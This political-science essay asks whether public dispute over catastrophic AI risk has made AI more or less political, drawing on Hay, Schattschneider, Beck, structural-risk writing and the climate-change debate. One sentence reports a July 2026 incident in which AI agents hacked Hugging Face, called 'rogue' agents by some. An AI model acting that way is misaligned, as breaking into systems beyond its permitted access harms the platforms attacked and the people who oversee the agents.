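# Did the dispute over AI risk make AI more political? Evidence from 2023 to 2026

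## What politicization means, and how AI risk became a public dispute

An issue is politicized when it becomes a matter of open public choice and dispute. It is depoliticized when the public loses that choice because governments hand it to experts, private actors take it over, or everyone talks as though no alternative existed. Political scientists developed both terms for subjects such as interest rates, privatization and the European Union, and now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the argument concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI leads to mass death, vast damage or lasting loss of human control. Since 2023, legislators, protesters, companies and candidates have fought over AI risk in public, but some critics hold that talk of AI risk takes choices about power and the economy out of politics. Whether the public dispute has made AI more political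 depends partly on what counts as political.

In everyday speech, "politicization" is usually a complaint. In *Rethinking Politicisation* (Palonen, Wiesner and colleagues, 2019), Kari Palonen traces the word through debates in the British and German parliaments and finds that most speakers used it to deplore something, such as the politicization of judges or schools. Claudia Wiesner, in the same collection, treats politicization as neither good nor bad in itself. The basic definition there is that to politicize something is to make it subject to political action when it wasn't before. This neutral sense is more useful here because an issue can become more political while the laws about it get worse.

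### Hay's scale

The British political scientist Colin Hay set out an influential model of politicization in *Why We Hate Politics* (2007). Hay defines politics as situations where people face a real choice, can act on it and can argue about it, and where the result affects others. He places matters settled by fate or nature outside politics, in the "realm of necessity". He divides politics itself into private life, public debate and government. An issue becomes more political as it moves from necessity through these three areas toward government, and less political as it moves back. The examples below follow the summary of Hay's model in *Comparing Strategies of (De)Politicisation in Europe* (Buller, Dönmez and colleagues, 2019).

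| Boundary | A step toward government | A step toward necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity and private life | People recognize that human action, and not nature alone, damages the environment | Ministers say that globalization leaves them no choice about an unwelcome policy |
| Private life and public debate | A charity or social movement raises awareness of a problem | People come to see obesity as the individual's responsibility and not that of business or government |
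| Public debate and government | An interest group's campaign leads to a law | A government hands a public function to an independent body or to the market |

An issue moves down the scale when a government passes the decision to an independent agency, even a powerful one, because elected politicians no longer answer for that decision directly.

Toplišek (2019), in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, argues that the model is linear and leaves out ideology and power, so it cannot explain why governments push issues downward. Buller and colleagues also ask where social structure fits, and whether such tidy steps simplify what happens in practice. These objections weaken the model's scale more as an explanation than as a description. It can still show that an issue has moved, but other evidence is needed to establish who moved it and for whose benefit.

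### Three forms of depoliticization

Matt Wood and Matt Flinders, also political scientists, matched a form of depoliticization to each downward step on Hay's scale.

Governmental depoliticization happens when ministers delegate decisions to bodies at arm's length from themselves. The standard example is an independent central bank, where the government sets an inflation target and the bank's officials set interest rates. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, calls central bank independence the most emblematic reform of this kind and notes that most capitalist states adopted it during the 1990s. Ministers can keep their influence, since they still choose the target, and they can deny responsibility when rates go up. Peter Burnham, whose work on British economic policy shaped the field, described this as "placing at one remove the political character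 of decision-making". On this view, depoliticization is itself a political act. Gordon Brown, who gave the Bank of England its independence as finance minister, liked to cite the decision as proof of his democratic credentials. Leighton's review of Hay's *Why We Hate Politics* draws the opposite lesson from the book, that giving power away to take an issue out of politics is different from giving it away so that citizens can deliberate.

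Societal depoliticization requires no decision by anyone in office. Matt Wood's *Rethinking Depoliticisation* describes how journalists, interest groups, politicians and celebrities can take an issue out of public life by discussing it less. If public discussion of obesity narrows to diet and willpower, for example, voters stop arguing about food advertising and prices, even though the law hasn't changed.

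In discursive depoliticization, speakers present an outcome as inevitable. A politician does this by telling voters that spending cuts are unavoidable. Wood and Flinders hold that it can occur in everyday conversation as well as in parliament, so a neighbour who repeats the politician's claim is doing it too.

An issue can be politicized in one way and depoliticized in another. Wood gives the example of IVF treatment, which governments may handle at arm's length while the public argues loudly about what society should allow. The same may be true of AI, which is a reason to measure several things separately rather than look for a single yes or no.

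### Four measures

The most common empirical test of politicization comes from research on the European Union that Pieter de Wilde and co-authors published in 2016. It requires three things. *Salience* is the attention an issue gets, which researchers can estimate by counting newspaper articles or parliamentary questions. *Participation*, short for the expansion of actors and audiences, is the entry of people and organizations beyond the first experts and officials. *Division*, or polarization, is the distance between positions, which grows as people adopt more extreme views or as fewer people remain neutral or undecided. An issue that gets heavy coverage but causes no disagreement therefore fails the test, as does a bitter dispute among a few civil servants.

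They also found that conflict over Europe was much weaker among ordinary citizens than in parliaments and the press, so a heated debate in a legislature is poor evidence of what voters care about. Wiesner adds, in Palonen and colleagues, that the usual indicators detect an issue only after the media or the parties have taken it up. Somebody must first describe the issue as political, as the women's movement did with the slogan "the personal is political", and the indicators may miss that early step.

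A more serious gap is that all three measures can rise while the main alternatives remain out of consideration. Wood gives the example of immigration. A country may talk about it every day, but if the only policy anyone discusses is to limit it as far as possible, the issue is depoliticized in the discursive sense. Parties could even fight fiercely over which of them would limit it more. A fourth measure, the *range of choice*, is therefore needed to track which alternatives people treat as open to decision.

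The idea is older than the three-part test. Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, goes back to the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Schattschneider's example was the segregated American South, where the regime kept race relations off the agenda partly by frightening people out of raising them, so what looked like agreement was repression. Two years later Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a related point against scholars who studied only open decisions. They argued that people also exercise power when they confine public debate to issues that do not threaten them. Campaigns can also widen the range of issues debated. Carpenter notes that before any parliament abolished slavery, campaigners had to petition legislatures that had assumed they could not or should not touch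 it. He concludes that a campaign's success should be judged by its long-run effect on the agenda as well as by the laws it wins or loses at the time.

For AI, the range of choice includes whether to build a system at all, who owns it and who bears the cost. Suppose a divided legislature argues for months, with many members of the public attending, about how a company should test its next model, but no legislator asks whether the company should build it. Salience, participation and division would all be high, but the range of choice would be narrow. This measure is less exact than the others because it can't be reduced to a count. The evidence has to come from what people proposed and which proposals their opponents felt obliged to answer.

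Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, found a split of roughly this kind. Applying the three-part test, they judged that AI had been thoroughly politicized since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. They then read 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, most of them from the following year. Thirteen texts were enthusiastic about AI, ten feared catastrophe, five criticized both camps and three presented several views. Across these groups, the researchers found that commentators tended to write as though AI acted by itself, leaving out its human developers, and to make assumptions about time that left less room for democratic intervention. The researchers concluded that AI was becoming political in a way that limited democratic control over it. This finding is suggestive but limited, because they chose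 the texts by hand and studied only commentators. Their study can show how some influential people talked about AI, but not how legislators or voters responded.

Division is also broader than *partisan polarization*, which is division along party lines. Scholars have often measured division by the distance between parties. But an issue can be intensely political without dividing the parties, for example if it sets scientists against companies or one wing of a party against another. Partisanship may also narrow the range of choice, if two parties settle into fixed positions and nobody sponsors proposals that suit neither. A widening gap between Republicans and Democrats would therefore be evidence of one kind of politicization, but it would not show how many alternatives were being considered.

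### Accident, misuse and structure

How people describe a danger affects what they treat as open to decision. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the AI governance scholars Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the common practice of dividing AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant a person employing AI unethically, for instance to fake a video for political disruption, and accidents meant a system behaving in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the immediate cause of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for attention to earlier causes, namely how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. *Structural risk*, in this sense, is the risk of harm that arises from incentives, competition and institutions rather than from a single misuser or malfunction.

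Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made it an ordinary accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Better software or more engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained.

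Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest telling the cases apart by imagining one person behaving differently. If restraining a single malicious user or making a single engineer more careful would greatly reduce the danger, the older categories are adequate. If the danger would stay about the same, the structure deserves the attention. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

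A structural description can make an issue more or less political on Hay's scale. A listener who takes competition between companies or countries as a fact of nature will place the danger in Hay's category of necessity, as critics of structural-risk language fear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead called safety a political challenge as well as a technical one, and wanted regulation, shared norms and international institutions to change the incentives.

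### How the dispute left expert circles in 2023

Governments had taken up AI well before the public dispute over AI risk began. In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported dozens of official hearings and nearly 20 national AI plans. The risk of an AI catastrophe still concerned mainly specialists. ChatGPT brought the subject to a much larger audience, and OpenAI then released GPT-4, a more powerful model, in March 2023.

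On May 16, 2023, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who had joined the call in March for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models (Fortune, 2023). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker all supported the idea of a federal AI agency. AI was by then a political issue, but senators could still agree on it across party lines. Participation in the hearing was narrow, however. Two of the three witnesses worked for companies, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) described the hearing as the first in a series meant to give industry leaders a forum.

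Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a single sentence that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman and the heads of two rival companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. According to the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the sentence was meant to "open up discussion". In Hay's terms, the organizers wanted to move a worry from private conversation into public debate. Because the sentence did not name a policy or say who should act, it could raise the salience of extinction risk without widening the range of choice.

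On November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that recognized AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The issue had reached heads of government, though at an invitation-only meeting. By December 2026 the dispute had spread through legislative fights, such as the one over California's safety bill SB 1047, into street campaigns, party politics and elections, mostly in the United States.

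## The case that structural-risk language takes AI out of politics

People who blame a danger on someone can demand that the person answer for it. If they blame competition, they may find nobody to hold to account. Critics of AI-risk talk build on this difference, and at its strongest their argument has five steps:

1. Analysts trace harm from AI to races and incentives that nobody chose.
2. The race then looks like a necessity, to which companies and governments can only adapt.
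3. The remedy becomes coordination, which experts and leading firms are best placed to arrange.
4. Choices about who owns AI, what investors fund and how people work drop from view.
5. The public has nothing left to decide.

This chain can work without anyone lying. An engineer can describe competitive pressure accurately, a minister can repeat the description, and a voter can conclude that voting won't change anything. The argument moves from talk of inevitability to delegation to public silence, so it combines the forms of depoliticization that Wood and Flinders described. Different authors endorse different steps, and some steps have much better support than others.

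The geographer Erik Swyngedouw supplied the model for this case in *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010), a paper about climate change. Swyngedouw objected to how governments and campaigners talked about the problem, and the argument did not rest on doubts about the science. They described a threat to humanity as a whole, which hides the difference between, say, an oil company's shareholders and a family on a flood plain. They blamed carbon dioxide as if it were an outside invader, and experts and managers then set about reducing it with measures such as carbon trading. Citizens could urge their leaders to act and could argue about targets, but the economic order that produced the emissions was no longer up for debate. Swyngedouw called this condition post-political.

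The argument applies imperfectly to AI, with "the race" in place of carbon dioxide. Billions of people emit carbon, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so it is harder to present the race as something no one in particular is responsible for. Climate change also became one of the most partisan subjects in the United States. Swyngedouw could answer that arguing over whether warming is real leaves the economy out of the debate, just as consensus does. That answer is reasonable, but it means party conflict alone could not refute the critique.

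### Harm that nobody chose

People who favor the structural view provide the material for the first step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that disasters from segregation to war can happen without anyone intending them. One of their examples is the First World War. On a prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking railway schedules pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) describes the AI race as a systemic risk in itself, and adds that regulation is harder to create and enforce when responsibility is spread so widely. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, drew on research into complex systems and wrote of feedback loops and emergent dynamics, terms that leave little room for blaming anyone.

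A critic can reply that somebody did choose, since army staffs wrote the railway schedules. A version of this objection came from within the field, in a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote. The post reuses the Uber crash as an example of structural causes. The commenter found it hard to believe that the engineers had not realized the car would be less safe without its emergency brake, and suggested that they put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that their jobs left them no choice. A comment in the same discussion lists the grades of fault that lawyers recognize between intent and accident, such as recklessness and negligence, which hold a person responsible in a way that talk of incentives may not.

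Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already answered the charge of fatalism in their original proposal. If analysts look only at the immediate cause, they warned, policy will also stop there, with ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for individuals. Tracing the causes further back adds points where policy can act. Within a country, they wrote, legislatures, agencies and courts can change every firm's incentives through regulation and liability, and the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. The problem is harder between countries, but they cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as cases where governments had cooperated.

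A structural account can also assign responsibility. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) examines how AI developers compete for high scores on standard tests. No single actor created this competition, and well-meaning people sustain it by following ordinary professional norms. Drawing on the political philosophers Iris Marion Young and Maeve McKeown, the paper nevertheless classes the resulting injustice as avoidable, because powerful agents who can change an unjust structure have a moral responsibility to do so. A speaker who traces harm to a structure can therefore go on to say either that something can be done about it or that nothing can.

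### From competition to necessity

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that companies usually go on to claim they have no choice. Each justifies its speed by pointing to less careful rivals at home or in China, until "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness." A pause, or even a public debate, then looks irresponsible. The arrival of human-level AI depends on funding and infrastructure decisions that executives and their investors are making, yet executives also describe it as inevitable.

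Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, attack race language more directly. They treat inevitability as one of five "decoys", topics that draw attention away from the networks of money and power behind the industry. They write that promoters of AI compare the US-China contest to the Manhattan Project or the space race but leave out the nuclear scientists who later worked against proliferation. They also question how much the companies really compete. Microsoft and OpenAI are partners as well as rivals, and a story of fierce competition helps firms push their workers harder and raise their market value. If they are right, the companies are partly staging the race, so it is wrong to say that nobody chose it.

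However, some of the people most afraid of the race concluded that it could be stopped. The March 2023 call for a pause described AI labs as locked in an out-of-control race, but asking them to pause makes sense only if they can stop. O'Sullivan would accept some measures that these campaigners might welcome, including proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research. This part of the critique applies better to companies that use the race as an excuse than to people who want the race to end.

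### Experts, firms and the missing economy

Some people recommend the third step openly. *Preventing AI safety politicization*, a forum post, advises effective altruists to frame AI safety as a technical problem where they can. Their philanthropic movement has funded a good deal of AI safety research. The author wants experts to craft solutions "before an issue enters the political arena" and cites nuclear safety and the ozone layer as precedents. The post also warns against letting the media present the subject as a contest between socialism and capitalism, in which people argue over whether to regulate technology companies at all. The author fears that one party might come to oppose AI safety measures altogether. This is tentative advice from one self-described non-expert, who also suggests forums that include lay citizens. It shows that depoliticization has advocates, but not how many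 people follow their advice.

This criticism fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe better than the charge of fatalism does. They wanted to widen the community that thinks about AI policy by adding social scientists and historians, but did not mention voters. Kilian likewise recommends scenario mapping, simulation and foresight exercises, which are mostly work for specialists.

Expert procedures can conceal judgments about values. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that regulators who sort AI systems by level of risk can make a political bargain look like an objective measurement. In this bargain, a ban on a few systems reassures citizens, while companies keep developing the rest with little interference. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that a risk threshold is useful only if it reflects values that a society accepts. The paper does not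 object to expertise itself, since it calls for the precise methods of traditional safety engineering.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that alarm about catastrophe gives industry insiders authority at the expense of democratic deliberation. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which the press and public figures exaggerate the threat from some marginal group. With AI, they say, the heads of the leading companies raise the alarm about their own products. This alarm may lead to licenses and computing thresholds, which can burden small developers more than large ones, depending on their design. But Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers also warn of extinction, so corporate interest cannot explain all of the alarm.

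Critics also charge that economic questions get ignored. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), an early catalog of the argument, lists claims that extinction talk benefits companies by making their technology sound powerful, encouraging investment, and letting them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance. Luccioni and LaCroix add energy, labor and the distribution of economic gains to the list, and say that decisions about these come to look like engineering. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives examples of what might then pass as "safe", including racist predictive policing and an algorithm that sets gig workers' pay to maximize a platform's profit, since both systems would be working as their owners intended.

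Risk experts do write about economic power. Zwetsloot and Dafoe named monopoly, job displacement and loss of privacy among the possible structural harms, and Kilian includes shifts in power. The 272 experts studied in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) placed power centralization and competitive dynamics among the most severe risks. A critic can still say that listing concentrated power as a danger is different from proposing to change who holds it. Vertesi and colleagues, for example, suggest higher taxes on capital gains and stronger antitrust enforcement, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe say nothing about ownership.

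In the final step, citizens give up, which O'Sullivan calls "learned helplessness". People hear that AI is too technical for them and that slowing it down would be irresponsible, so they leave it to engineers. The essay points out that people do not need to understand combustion engines to debate transport policy. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also distinguished the people most vulnerable to AI's risks from those responsible for dealing with them, mainly developers and governments. The paper treats this as normal, since passengers do not certify aircraft either. It becomes a democratic problem when the officials who act for the public are not accountable to the public.

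### Four themes in 31 texts

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues provide the fullest evidence about language. They treat AI as what the historian Reinhart Koselleck called a mobilizing concept, one that describes a future and helps bring it about. They looked for recurring themes in their 31 texts, compared the technical claims with AI research, and asked what kind of politics the claims implied. They grouped the results under four headings.

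The first is human nature. Commentators compared human with machine intelligence, and the researchers feared this would encourage people to hand decisions to machines that nobody could hold to account. Enthusiasts and those who feared catastrophe also wrote about "humanity" as though AI would affect everyone alike. This makes it harder to organize politically, because people usually organize around an interest that others do not share. For example, a badly paid data worker in a poor country and a shareholder in a rich one share few political demands.

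On agency, the researchers add that if AI seems to act by itself, people can only react to it. They quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, who says that when a "sexist" AI system rejects a woman's résumé, she is subject to the power of the people who wrote the code and of those who decided to use it. Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar complaint about descriptions of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the technology.

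The two camps differed most on economics. Enthusiasts wanted free competition, and the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that big AI companies should be allowed to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". Those who feared catastrophe accepted regulation, but mainly against existential threats, and said less about who might lose work. Both camps also saw AI accelerating toward a single future and demanded urgent action. Legislatures are slow, and in an emergency people tend to hand power to whoever seems best able to respond, which here meant the technology companies. Even the critical texts called for immediate action, although they did not treat the future as fixed.

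The researchers call this way of talking about AI a "depoliticising political mechanism". They do not report how many texts contained each theme, so it is hard to tell whether their quotations show a general habit or are a few vivid examples. Many of their technical objections rest on tests of GPT-4 and similar models, and newer systems have overcome a number of the limits they describe. Their political argument does not depend on those limits, since a short timetable can be accurate and still be used as an excuse to avoid debate. But if the danger is close, critics also need to explain how a democracy could act in time.

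### Which language the critics attack

Few of these writers are attacking the idea of structural risk itself.

| Critic | Main target | What the critic holds |
|---|---|---|
| A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* | The accident and structural labels | They can hide a decision that somebody made |
| Vertesi and colleagues | Talk of inevitability and races, and of safety | The race looks necessary, and finance and ownership drop from view |
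| O’Sullivan | Talk of superintelligence and extinction | The race rules out a pause, and citizens feel helpless |
| Luccioni and LaCroix | Talk of catastrophe | Insiders gain authority, and choices about energy and labor become technical |
| Garibay-Petersen and colleagues | Commentators' talk in general | The future looks fixed, and people can only react |
| Deepak P. | Official AI safety programs | Governments and companies lead, and structural harm stays hidden |

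Deepak P. wants more attention to structural harm. Vertesi and colleagues offer a structural analysis in which investors and boards constrain chief executives, and removing one member of the network would not stop the rest. This closely resembles the one-person test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed. Because these critics also use structural arguments, the case against structural-risk language is partly a reconstruction that combines complaints about talk of extinction with complaints about talk of an AI race. These complaints may be hard to separate partly because the argument developed largely in the press. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that scholars had rarely developed it rigorously.

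*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* offers a rival diagnosis. It examines what happens when governments treat AI as a security threat, and argues for returning AI to ordinary policymaking through risk management. But *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* suggests that risk management may hide political choices.

### From language to effects

The critics make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that influential people describe AI in ways that hide choices, which a close reading of texts can support. The second is that this language leads fewer people to take part or legislators to consider fewer options. Texts alone cannot establish the second claim, because a reader who meets the phrase "out-of-control race" might feel helpless but might also join a protest.

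*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes the second claim, that narratives about AI risk constrain government decisions. O'Sullivan cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. As the essay acknowledges, the order also covered civil rights, competition and labor. The government may also simply have found the warnings persuasive. Deepak P. sees an effect in European law, because a 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act mostly used "safety" to mean the safety of people, while a 2023 announcement referred to ensuring that AI is safe. But the announcement was a press release, and the same sentence included a promise to respect fundamental rights and democracy.

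*Agentic AI* (2026) uses a more convincing method, but it studies the blocking of online advertisements. It compares who could contest the rules in two periods. From 2006 to 2011, users and the communities that maintained blocking lists could argue about what to block. By the second period, 2019 to 2024, Google and the advertising industry had settled that question through technical standards. The comparison identifies a choice that people lost, but the paper attributes the loss to technical design, not to talk of risk.

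Some versions of the effects claim are almost impossible to test. Vertesi and colleagues argue that critics, regulators and even communities consulted about design can end up strengthening the industry. *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023) similarly warns that controversies can reinforce the idea of "AI" if nobody questions it. These warnings may be right, but if opposition also counts as support, no amount of opposition could be evidence against the critique.

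### Five predictions

To be testable, the critique has to rule something out. These five predictions follow from its steps, although the critics did not put them in this form:

1. Few kinds of people take part. Experts, officials and leading companies should dominate disputes over AI risk. It would count against the critique if unions, artists, small firms or religious groups joined in and affected the result.

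2. The public stays passive. People who believe that nobody can stop the race should seldom protest, petition or vote on AI. If they do act, their reasons matter, because a protest over electricity bills would not show that warnings of catastrophe had moved anyone.

3. The parties do not divide. A common danger with a technical remedy should give them little to fight about. This is the weakest of the tests, since the critique could survive a party fight over a narrow set of options.

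4. Decisions move away from elected bodies. Agencies, expert institutes and the companies themselves should settle the important questions, often through voluntary commitments. Laws that legislators passed after an open fight would be evidence against this, particularly if the laws bound the companies.

5. Power and the economy stay off the agenda. Proposals about ownership, investment and work should be rare in disputes over AI risk, or so marginal that opponents can ignore them. This prediction matters most, since the critique could survive the failure of the other four if people argued only about the terms on which the same few companies build AI.

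## The case that disputes over risk made AI more political

A warning about AI can also start a political dispute. Suppose a researcher says that the next generation of models could help someone build a biological weapon. A legislator who believes the warning drafts a bill. It might require companies that train very large models to test them for dangerous abilities and let them be sued if they don't, roughly as California's SB 1047 proposed. The companies hire lobbyists and recruit small firms and investors who think the bill might hurt them too. If the bill's supporters start losing, they also look for allies, perhaps unions or parents' groups, who bring demands the researcher never considered. The dispute can then widen from how to test models to who should control the industry.

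On this account, naming a danger makes AI more political because someone eventually proposes to make others act. Critics of AI-risk talk expect it to make the public less engaged, while their opponents expect it to get more people involved. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on how people argue about AI catastrophe, supports a cautious version of the second view. It holds that competing interpretations of the danger can, under certain conditions, create coalitions, policy demands and collective action. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also rejects the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It argues that such talk strengthens the case for regulating AI now, and that technology executives probably owe their prominence to the power and money they already had.

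### How conflicts spread

Schattschneider (1957) explained the theory behind this account in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*. For example, if Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, he changes the balance of forces whatever he does. In a dispute, the side that is winning would therefore rather keep others out, while the losing side may try to bring them in.

Schattschneider called these two efforts the privatization and the socialization of conflict. Privatization here means keeping a dispute among the original parties. It works best when government has no power to intervene, because the loser then has nobody to appeal to. Schattschneider therefore saw attacks on government, often made in the name of saving public money, as a way to keep private conflicts private. This suggests that an AI company that asks for voluntary standards instead of a law may be trying to limit how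 many opponents it faces, as well as its obligations.

Slow legislatures can help a conflict spread. Schattschneider pointed out that every delay caused by two chambers and separated powers gives someone a chance to agitate, though many people think these arrangements frustrate democracy. People have many chances to draw others into a dispute over a bill that has to get through several committees, two chambers and a governor, but they may have none when a company decides privately when to release a model.

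However, Schattschneider also thought that the greatest threat to any cause was a bigger and perhaps irrelevant quarrel that took away the public's attention. A fight over human extinction could therefore draw attention away from a fight over wages, or the reverse. So the critics could be right that the economy is missing from the debate, even if the dispute over risk has drawn more people in.

The process can also fail at the start, if nobody responds to the warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which asks how to mobilize the public over AI, questions whether warnings of extinction can build the necessary movement. But Schattschneider's mechanism can work without a frightened public, because a company will fight a costly bill whether or not voters believe the warning behind it. The company's opponents may then recruit people who care about a different issue.

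### Beck on decisions that nobody voted for

Schattschneider explains how a dispute grows, but not why people would come to see a company's engineering decisions as their business. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck offered an answer in *Risk Society* (1992). In the industrial democracies he described, citizens had a say over what parliaments did, but decisions about investment and technology counted as private, even when they changed daily life more than most laws. People accepted this arrangement, which Beck summed up as "Progress replaces voting," because they expected technical progress to make everyone better off.

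Beck's extreme case was medicine. West German clinics began using in vitro fertilization while expert commissions were still writing reports on its possible consequences. By early 1984, more than 600 children had been born this way, and the clinics had long waiting lists. Beck wrote that politicians would have caused a scandal if they had made such a momentous change without parliamentary or public debate. AI companies have a similar freedom when they release a new kind of system to millions of people before legislators have discussed it.

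This arrangement starts to fail when people recognize a danger. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986), the book's opening chapter, Beck gave the example of West Germany's dying forests. Once people accepted that industry was destroying the forests, politicians and the public began to interfere in product planning and technical equipment, which managers had been used to deciding alone. Companies faced official checks, lawsuits and collapsing markets. Beck added that preventing catastrophes could require "a reorganization of power and authority".

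In his 2008 lecture *World at Risk*, Beck defined danger as something nature causes and risk as something people cause. Every risk therefore involves a decision, and the people harmed can ask who made it and who profited. They can also argue about what counts as proof and who should pay compensation. In AI law, for example, the burden of proof falls on developers if they must show that a model is safe before release, but shifts toward victims if the law only allows lawsuits after an injury.

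This is a strong reply to the claim that risk language makes AI look like fate. But Beck also warned about risk debates that consist only of measurements. In 1985, a German expert council reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck compared this to saying that two men ate an average of one apple each when one man ate both. The council's next sentence mentioned dangerous concentrations in some children living near industrial sites. An estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity can similarly leave out who would suffer first from lesser harms, and who profits in the meantime.

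*From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, a paper on Beck's political economy, raises the related difficulty that, in Beck's account, worry about industrial harms replaces older disputes about how to distribute wealth, housing and jobs. If the same happened with AI, the public could win the right to inspect a company's laboratory without ever discussing its profits.

### An unequal and poorly informed contest

A dispute over risk can make AI more political even if the contest is unfair. Schattschneider called organization "the mobilization of bias" because every organization makes some conflicts easier to pursue than others. Wikisum's *Schattschneider* also quotes his 1960 book on the pluralist heaven, where the chorus "sings with a strong upper-class accent". An AI company can pay for campaign advertising that a tenants' association could never afford, so a dispute that draws in both can still favor the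 company.

Wider participation does not necessarily make the debate better informed. *Why do we need social singularity?* warns that financial interests heavily shape the debate and encourage motivated reasoning. *AI populism's warning shots*, a 2026 article in the newsletter jasmi.news, observed that people who cared a lot about AI no longer necessarily knew a lot about it.

The result may not even be more democratic. Beck wrote that during the SARS outbreak in Asia, fear gave authoritarian measures new legitimacy, and people complained more about inefficient officials than about lost civil rights. Fear of AI could likewise lead voters to welcome more surveillance. The issue would then be more political on Hay's scale, because government had taken it up, but citizens might have less control than before.

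Some technologists nevertheless welcome political debate about AI. In *Making AI Political*, the AI researcher Togelius (2025) sympathizes with colleagues who want to keep a fine technology out of politics, but argues that a democratic society has to discuss what affects everyone. Leaving the law unchanged is also a decision. Togelius names the concentration of power among the few developers of the largest models as one of the most obvious issues to debate. This suggests that a debate about AI can still address economic power, though it doesn't show that legislators will take up the subject.

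### Two lessons from climate change

Climate change is the obvious precedent, because scientists' warnings about it also led to a long public dispute. Scholars disagree about whether that dispute helped. *The politicization of climate change* (Pepermans and Maeseele, 2016) distinguishes two camps. The consensus-building camp, which dominates the academic literature, sees politicization as a major obstacle to action and looks for ways to communicate that unite people. The critical debate camp thinks consensus is the problem because, as Swyngedouw argued, it has removed real choices from discussion. Pepermans and Maeseele side with the critical debate camp and hold that only its approach can change society and keep it democratic.

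*Rethinking Political Contestation over Climate Change* (Machin 2015) makes the case for disagreement in more detail. Machin asks why climate policy had barely moved even though climate politics had become very noisy, and blames the widespread belief that people must overcome their disagreements before they can act. Politicians who hold this belief offer solutions that seem to require no sacrifice from anyone. In 2014, for example, President Obama and the British prime minister David Cameron both denied that cutting emissions had to conflict with economic growth.

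Economic calculations can hide a disagreement in the same way. In 2006, the Stern Review, commissioned by the British government, put the cost of acting on climate change at about 1 percent of the world's output each year and the cost of doing nothing at 5 percent. The conclusion depends partly on giving future generations the same weight as people alive today, a choice other economists questioned. Machin argues that voters could reasonably disagree about it too.

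Machin gives five reasons to welcome disagreement:

- It is inevitable, since people with different livelihoods and values will not see the climate in the same way.
- It produces ideas that a search for consensus would push aside.
- It arouses the passions that bring people into politics.
- It gives dissent a legitimate outlet, so that extremists are not the only visible opposition.
- It makes real decisions possible, because people can choose only when they have alternatives.

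Machin adds the condition that opponents must accept democracy and respect each other's right to disagree. Disputes about AI have not always met it. According to jasmi.news, someone fired 13 shots at an Indiana councilman's home after he approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

Machin's boldest suggestion is that calls for consensus have made climate denial worse. The evidence is thin. Denial grew while experts and politicians were stressing consensus, but business campaigns or party leaders could have caused that growth. Wendler (2022) found that the effects of climate politicization on policy-making were still unknown. The climate precedent therefore gives two sets of predictions about AI and little basis for choosing between them in advance.

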